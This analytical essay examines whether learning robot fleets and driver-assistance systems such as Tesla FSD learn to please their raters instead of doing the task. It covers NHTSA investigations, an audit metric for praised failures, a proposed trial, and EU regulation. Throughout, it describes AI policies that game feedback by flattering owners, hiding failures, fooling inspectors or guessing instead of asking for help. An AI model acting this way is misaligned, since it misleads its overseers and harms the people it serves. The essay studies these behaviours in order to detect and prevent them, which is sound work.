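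NHTSA's investigation into how FSD performs in poor visibility began in October 2024, after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which means it had found enough evidence to suspect a significant defect. The investigation now covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that FSD failed to recognize reduced visibility and didn't alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

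Tesla told NHTSA that a later update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes. The agency wasn't convinced that updates had fixed the problem, because failures occurred both before and after them. Tesla also acknowledged that limits in its data may have led it to report too few crashes. NHTSA could still close the case without finding a defect, or it could seek a recall.

The calculation for updates A and B used a single average chance that a driver would notice an error, but fog and glare can obscure the view of both the camera and the driver at the same time. If drivers catch 95% of errors on clear days and 50% in fog, a fleet that learned from interventions would get the least complete feedback in the conditions where it most needs correction.

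Neither investigation is about engagement, and neither had produced a final finding in the most recent reports. More crashes have since come to light. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings that list one of the two systems as in use in each crash, which does not mean that the system caused it. Redactions limit what the public can learn from the filings.

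### What replaces the driver in driverless fleets

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no one in the driver's seat, so interventions can't become rarer because a driver has relaxed. The company has driven far fewer miles than Tesla's customers, but its miles were unsupervised. They totaled more than 200 million by December 2026, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

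Tesla's driverless operation is smaller. Its robotaxis had driven almost two million unsupervised miles by the end of September, according to ABC Color's *Tesla reduce un 19,5 % su beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026). In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that this figure may include supervised driving. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger couldn't take over even in an emergency.

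The two kinds of fleet overlap at Tesla. The release notes that Tessie reproduces describe a single model for FSD, robotaxis and a feature that brings a parked car to its owner. Errors missed by drivers who supervise the system could therefore end up in cars with no driver. In the earlier example, removing the driver would leave 0.8 uncorrected errors per 100 miles with update A and 1.0 with update B. If the company used interventions to decide which version was ready to drive alone, it would choose B, even though B makes more errors.

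A company that runs driverless cars still needs to know whether they are driving well, and passengers can rate their trips. But passengers don't have to watch the road, and many will be looking at a phone. Their ratings probably depend on comfort, waiting time and whether they arrived on time. Someone who is late for a flight may prefer a car that speeds. These ratings are closer to a household customer's approval than to a safety driver's intervention, and they would be a poor basis for training a car to drive around pedestrians.

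Requests for remote assistance provide another signal. When one of Waymo's cars is unsure what to do, for example at a blocked road, it can ask a person at the company for advice while it remains in control. Here the car, rather than a driver, decides when to involve a person, so the number of requests depends both on how often it meets a difficult situation and on how often it recognizes the difficulty and asks. If a company rewarded its cars for making fewer requests, they could learn to handle the roads better, or they could learn to guess instead of asking, and the people giving advice can't correct mistakes that the cars don't report.

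Data on traffic violations don't depend on passengers or on whether the car asks for input. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases in which Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software. A passenger might not have noticed, or might have been glad to avoid the delay. Such checks work only where someone is watching for violations, and the law doesn't cover everything that makes driving safe.

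Crashes matter most, but serious ones are too rare to guide frequent updates. If a driverless fleet has one major collision per million miles, then by the sample-size rule, showing that a new version has reduced that rate by 20% takes roughly 400 million miles with each version. At 10 million miles a month, the comparison would take the fleet more than six years. So engineers have to rely on simulations and on more frequent events, such as hard braking and near misses. A car can't improve those measures by making its passenger feel safe, but it could improve some of them without becoming safer, for instance by braking too gently in an emergency.

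## How to tell whether a fleet is exploiting people, and how to prevent it

Ratings, renewals and interventions all come from people the fleet may have influenced, so none of them alone can show whether it has influenced them. A company can learn more by having an independent reviewer check a sample of the same jobs. The most informative jobs are those the reviewer finds were done badly, because a robot that has learned to please people will get good ratings for more of them.

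### Failures that people praise

Let z be the verdict of an independent check on an episode, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let y be the label from the resident or driver. The central measure is

F = P(y = 1 | z = 0)

F is the share of failed episodes that the person still labels good. In a supervised car, where the absence of an intervention counts as a good label, F is the share of errors that nobody corrects. In the earlier example, F was 10% for the current version and 30% for update B, even though update B had the lowest intervention rate.

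The table follows two imaginary fleets that start from the same release. Residents always approve 95% of the jobs done properly.

| | First release | Fourth release, learning the task | Fourth release, learning to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs done properly | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Failed jobs that residents approve (F) | 20% | 20% | 57.5% |
| All jobs that residents approve | 80% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

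Both fleets have the same approval by the fourth release. If F stays flat from release to release while success rises, the fleet is learning the task. If F keeps rising, the fleet is probably learning to please. A real fleet could do some of each.

Williams and colleagues came close to measuring F in their booking experiment. The booking tool always failed, so every good rating followed a failed booking.

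To measure F in homes, a company has to randomly choose which jobs to check and hide the choice from the robot, which could otherwise learn to work carefully only on those jobs. It also has to ask for a rating after every checked job. With robots in 100,000 homes, operators who check 1% of jobs would judge about 10,000 jobs a day and find about 1,000 failures if the robots succeed 90% of the time. Detecting a rise in F from 20% to 22% would then take about a week of failures from each release. At 99% success it would take more than two months, so F becomes harder to measure as the robots improve.

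### Small groups

An overall average can hide a large change in a small group. Suppose F rises from 20% to 80% in the 2% of homes where people are gameable and doesn't change elsewhere. The overall figure rises only from 20% to 21.2%, which a company could easily dismiss as noise. Within the group, a dozen failures from each release would be enough to reveal the change, and the group produces about 20 failures a day. Even a rise from 20% to 30% in this group would be detectable in about two weeks.

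It is hard to know which homes to check. A company could start with groups that its policy might recognize, such as people who live alone or rarely inspect the robot's work. But the assistant in one of the follow-up experiments learned to target people by whether they liked red or blue, which nobody would have listed in advance. Engineers could therefore search half of the data for groups with a high F and use the other half to confirm the results. Without this second step, testing 50 groups at the usual 5% threshold would flag two or three by chance alone.

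These checks require information about who is lonely or easily persuaded. The robot's policy should not have that information, so it would be safer for an outside auditor to hold it.

### Other reasons the measure can rise

F can rise without any feedback gaming. Residents who come to trust a robot look less closely at its work, so they approve more failures even if it behaves as before. To estimate this effect, a company can keep some homes on an old version. If F rises by 8 points with the new releases and by 5 points with the old one, the company has only 3 points left to explain. The correction is imperfect because residents will trust an improved robot more than an unimproved one.

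Showing recordings of the robot's failures to people who have never met it could help explain why residents approve more of those failures than before. If the strangers also approve more, the failures have become harder to see. If only the residents do, the cause is more likely to be trust, or something the robot has done to win them over.

F can also rise because the mix of failures changes. Suppose a robot fails at 20 of 100 jobs. Ten of the failures are obvious, and residents approve 10% of them. The other ten are hard to see, and residents approve 60% of them. F is 7 out of 20, or 35%. If an update then fixes eight of the obvious failures and changes nothing else, F rises to 6.2 out of 12, or about 52%, although the robot is better and hasn't learned to hide anything.

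For this reason a company should also count praised failures per 100 jobs. In this example the rate falls from 7 to 6.2. In the table above, it falls from 4 to 2 in the fleet that learned the task and rises to 11.5 in the fleet that learned to please. Comparing failures of the same kind, such as creased shirts with creased shirts, would also help.

Honesty can also raise F. Someone may thank a robot for admitting that it couldn't get a burnt pan clean, and a company shouldn't train its robots to stop making such admissions. The company should therefore ask residents separately whether they think the robot finished the job and whether they were satisfied, and use only the first answer to calculate F.

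Even a careful version of F misses harm from jobs that succeed. The laundry robot that put clothes where owners couldn't find them may have washed and folded every item properly. To detect that kind of harm, someone has to measure what happens to the people.

### A trial that would separate the three views

Researchers with access to a company's robots could assign homes at random to four groups. In the first, the shared policy learns from residents' ratings and can use everything the robot observes. In the second, it learns from independent checks of the task. In the third, it learns from residents' ratings but can't use household features, such as who lives there and what the robot remembers about them. The fourth group keeps the policy it started with.

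Researchers would collect ratings and checks in every home, so that the groups differ only in what the policies learn from. They would also choose each group's releases by the signal that trains that group's policy. If the company picked every release by renewals, it could push all the learning groups towards engagement.

Each learning group needs several separately trained policies. Three thousand homes that share one policy show only one result of a training method, and another run could turn out differently by chance. In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, Q-learning learned the unintended strategy in three of five runs. A reasonable design would have three pools of 1,000 homes for each kind of training, with a separate policy for each pool, and another 1,000 homes on the frozen version.

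To test whether pooling protects people better than learning home by home, the trial also needs perhaps 1,000 robots that each learn alone. That brings the total to 11,000 homes, which would need slightly more robots than 1X's California factory has the capacity to build in its first year. A pilot could use pools of 100 homes, about the size of the fleet that learned to pack phones, but each pool would contain only about two gameable households.

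To measure lonely people better, researchers should keep each pool representative and check more jobs in the homes they are concerned about, rather than recruit extra lonely people. Robots learning from a pool with too many lonely people could adopt a tactic they would not learn from an ordinary pool, such as praising owners instead of finishing the job.

The main outcomes would be F, praised failures per 100 jobs and the success rate, overall and in small groups. Interviewers, not the robot, would also ask residents about loneliness, contact with other people, spending on the robot and chores they still do themselves. The interviewers could show residents recordings of what their robot does and ask if they want it to continue.

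The trial should last at least a year, with measurements every three months, because dependence takes time to develop and novelty wears off. Afterwards, every home would get the frozen version for another three months. If people still can't find their own clothes at the end of that period, withdrawing a bad release isn't enough to undo its effects.

| View | Learning from ratings | Learning from task checks | Ratings without household features | Robots learning alone |
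|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleets become engagement optimizers | F rises with each release, most of all in small groups | F stays close to the frozen version's | F rises where a tactic works on most people | F rises, but more slowly for weak tactics |
| Fleets optimize tasks | F stays flat and success rises | F stays flat and success rises | F stays flat and success rises | F stays flat; success rises slowly |
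| Pooling protects people | F rises less than for robots learning alone | F stays flat | F stays flat, even in small groups | F rises in homes where a tactic works strongly |

The view that fleets optimize tasks has a narrow form and a stronger one. The narrow form covers only fleets whose labels are about objects, so it predicts only the results for task checks. The table row for this view uses the stronger form, that residents' ratings mostly follow the quality of the work anyway.

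The comparison between the two ratings groups would probably be the most informative. If F rises in small groups only when the policy can use household features, conditioning on the person is the problem, and pooling protects people when the policy lacks those features. If F rises equally in both ratings groups, the robots have probably found faults that hardly anyone notices, and hiding personal information won't help. Residents might also become more dependent in the group with task checks. That would be evidence against blaming the labels, since people can come to rely on a robot because it is useful.

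A flat result would be reassuring only for similar robots, because a robot that can't speak may never learn a tactic that a talking robot would learn in a week.

The trial is also ethically difficult because researchers would use a training method they suspect will harm some participants. Residents would have to consent to this, but telling them that a robot may learn to flatter them will change how they rate it. Researchers should set a stopping rule beforehand, such as pausing a pool's updates if F in any listed group rises 10 points more than it does with the frozen version.

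### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Independent labels address the problem most directly, since they take the resident's approval out of training. They also take staff time, intrude on privacy, and miss things an outsider can't judge. Their main weakness is that a policy can learn to fool the inspector. Similarly, some simulated assistants learned subtler manipulation when a second model filtered their training data. A company should therefore keep some checks out of training altogether and vary what inspectors look for.

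Delayed outcomes help with another weakness. Williams and colleagues point out that people may approve of something now and only later discover the harm. A company could ask again after a week or a month, when the owner has probably found the dirty plates at the back of the stack. But answers arrive slowly, fewer people reply, and it is hard to tell which job they are judging. Worse, training on a reward that covers months credits the robot for changing the owner, as the long-horizon recommender showed. It is therefore safer to use delayed outcomes to reject a release than to train the robot to maximize them.

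Withholding personal features makes it harder for a policy to single people out, but it also disadvantages those who need different treatment, like the wheelchair user who wants the cups on a low shelf. Even without those features, a policy may recognize people by how they react, as the simulated assistant did. Krueger and colleagues add that removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't give it an incentive to leave them as they are. A robot without personal information can still change people by accident.

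Carroll and colleagues propose limiting such changes directly, even though nobody can define every good or bad one. Designers instead list some "safe shifts", changes in people's tastes that they trust, and measure how far a new recommender would move people from them. In their notation, π is the recommender's policy, x_t is the item a person chooses at time t, u_t^π is the tastes the person develops under that policy, and u_t^safe is the tastes they would have after a safe shift. The distance is

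D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe]

D is large when people like what they choose but would have liked it much less if the recommender had not changed them. The sum runs over the whole interaction, and E averages over the possible choices.

A designer can estimate D before release. The designer trains a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it can infer their present tastes and predict their next choice. To simulate the new recommender, the model predicts a choice from the first slate, adds it to the person's history, and repeats. Carroll and colleagues suggest two references for u_t^safe: the tastes people started with, and those they would develop with random recommendations. With the second reference, their earlier figures give a gap of 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58 for the long-horizon recommender and 5.71 − 2.01 = 3.70 for the myopic one.

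In their simulation, the learned model predicted changes in taste almost as well as one given the true rules, and recommenders penalized for a large D avoided manipulation while still getting engagement. The method requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and it works best with records from many different recommenders. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so the method will penalize some harmless policies.

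For robots, homes on the frozen version could serve as the reference. If owners there ask the robot to find something once every two days, and owners with a new release ask three times a day, the company should find out why before going further. But a useful robot is supposed to change some habits. A family that stops ironing probably bought the robot for that purpose, so someone has to decide which habits the limit covers.

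A company can also separate the staff who measure retention from those who train the robots and choose releases, to avoid accidentally selecting for dependence as in the laundry example. But this deprives engineers of useful information, since customers sometimes cancel because the robot breaks things. The separation can also fail without anyone noticing if complaints or ratings stand in for renewals, or if an executive who sees both sets of figures makes the final choice. Krueger and colleagues warn that when engineers don't know what is keeping an incentive hidden, an innocent change to the training process can reveal it.

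Staged release limits how many people a bad version reaches. A company might send an update to 1% of homes, then 10%, and then everyone, with the previous version ready to restore. Staging also delays safety fixes. In a fleet of 10,000, the first stage would include 100 homes and perhaps two gameable households, so a good result would be almost no evidence that the update is safe for gameable households. Short stages also miss slow effects, and people in a small trial may like a version that flatters them, as they seem to have done before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update.

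### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU AI Act bans subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only if several conditions are all met, including actual or reasonably likely harm. The act's explanatory text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes significant harm to physical or psychological health or to financial interests.

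A fleet operator must not sell or use a robot that meets these conditions, so it needs to test for them. The words "or the effect" mean that a company can break the law without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The wording is less clear about whether the ban covers a trick that nobody designed, because "purposefully" suggests that someone or something has a purpose. A robot that hides dirty plates seems deceptive but probably does too little harm to be banned, whereas one that leads a lonely person to give up their friends could do enough harm, perhaps without deceiving anyone. A company that had watched F rise for a year and kept releasing updates would find it hard to argue that the effect was an accident.

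A July 2026 change to the AI Act complicates this for robots. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery moved to a part of the act's annex where only a few of the act's provisions apply to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists those provisions, and Article 5, which contains the manipulation ban, isn't among them. Read literally, the list exempts high-risk safety systems in machines from the ban.

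Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, since the regulation's preamble contains a promise not to reduce protection, and a court might read the list differently. Systems used only for convenience or user assistance don't count as safety components unless a failure would endanger people, so a separate conversation system in a robot would normally remain under the ban. It is much less clear whether the ban applies when one shared policy controls both a robot's speech and arms that could injure someone.

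### Rules for machines that learn

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and requires makers to consider, before sale, hazards that could foreseeably arise as a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" develops. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The machine must block changes to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, including while it is learning. Makers must provide for records of safety decisions to be kept for one year and records of safety software versions for five.

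A fleet operator would therefore have to define each robot's task, test releases against that definition and keep a history of versions. But the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. A robot that learns by itself overnight seems to qualify, while one that changes only when the company sends an update may not. An update also doesn't count as a "substantial modification" if the maker planned it.

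These rules apply even to behaviour that nobody intended. However, they define a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a robot that gradually makes its owner dependent would fall outside that definition unless the dependence damaged the owner's health. The rules also require makers to reduce operators' psychological stress and avoid a work rate set by the machine. This might apply to a warehouse fleet that learned to deliver shelves at whatever pace made people pick items fastest.

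The regulation may not apply to home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use when they fall under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment, and a robot that folds laundry could plausibly count as one. It also excludes motor vehicles. For the machines it does cover, the European Commission must add requirements equivalent to those for high-risk AI, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will include monitoring products after sale, which could give regulators a basis for requesting figures such as F.

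### Rules on device data

The EU's Data Act governs who can use data from connected products. Under the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a company may use readily available non-personal data from a device only under a contract with the user. A robot maker would therefore need such a contract to train on records of its robots' joint positions, for example. Recordings of residents are personal data, so data protection law applies to them.

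None of this limits what a policy may learn from data the company obtained properly. An owner can agree to share everything and still get a robot that has learned to flatter them. But the Data Act may help people detect the problem. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025), which sets out draft amendments from November 2025, shows that the act covers giving users the data from their devices and passing it to other recipients. A few thousand owners could in principle send their robots' logs to independent researchers, who could compare what the robots did with what the owners thought of it.

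### UN rules on driver assistance

Supervised cars in Europe fall under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems. Tesla says that many of the regulation's paragraphs restrict what such a system may do and in what conditions, and that the emphasis on fixed rules conflicts with a neural network that learns to drive from examples. Tesla has asked for five exemptions, which it must support with evidence that FSD is at least as safe.

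Two of the requests would let FSD start manoeuvres by itself, on highways and elsewhere, without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel, provided a camera can monitor the driver. Another would let the car begin a manoeuvre regardless of the driver state it detects, even right after a warning about inattention. The remaining requests concern cornering forces and the speed limit.

A rule that restricts the car when its driver isn't paying attention works whatever the reason for the inattention, so it can address complacency that nobody intended to cause. But it assesses each driver separately. If a smoother software release makes drivers slower to notice errors while their eyes stay on the road, a camera may detect nothing wrong with any of them.

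Tesla's evidence doesn't settle the matter. Tesla reports no collisions due to FSD in 793,000 miles of European testing, but its own engineering drivers supervised the cars. It also says its comparisons from customers' cars are observational, not from a randomized experiment. Tesla could run such an experiment by assigning releases to owners at random and having reviewers check a sample of drives for errors, including drives with no intervention. Regulators could then see whether a new release left more of its errors uncorrected.
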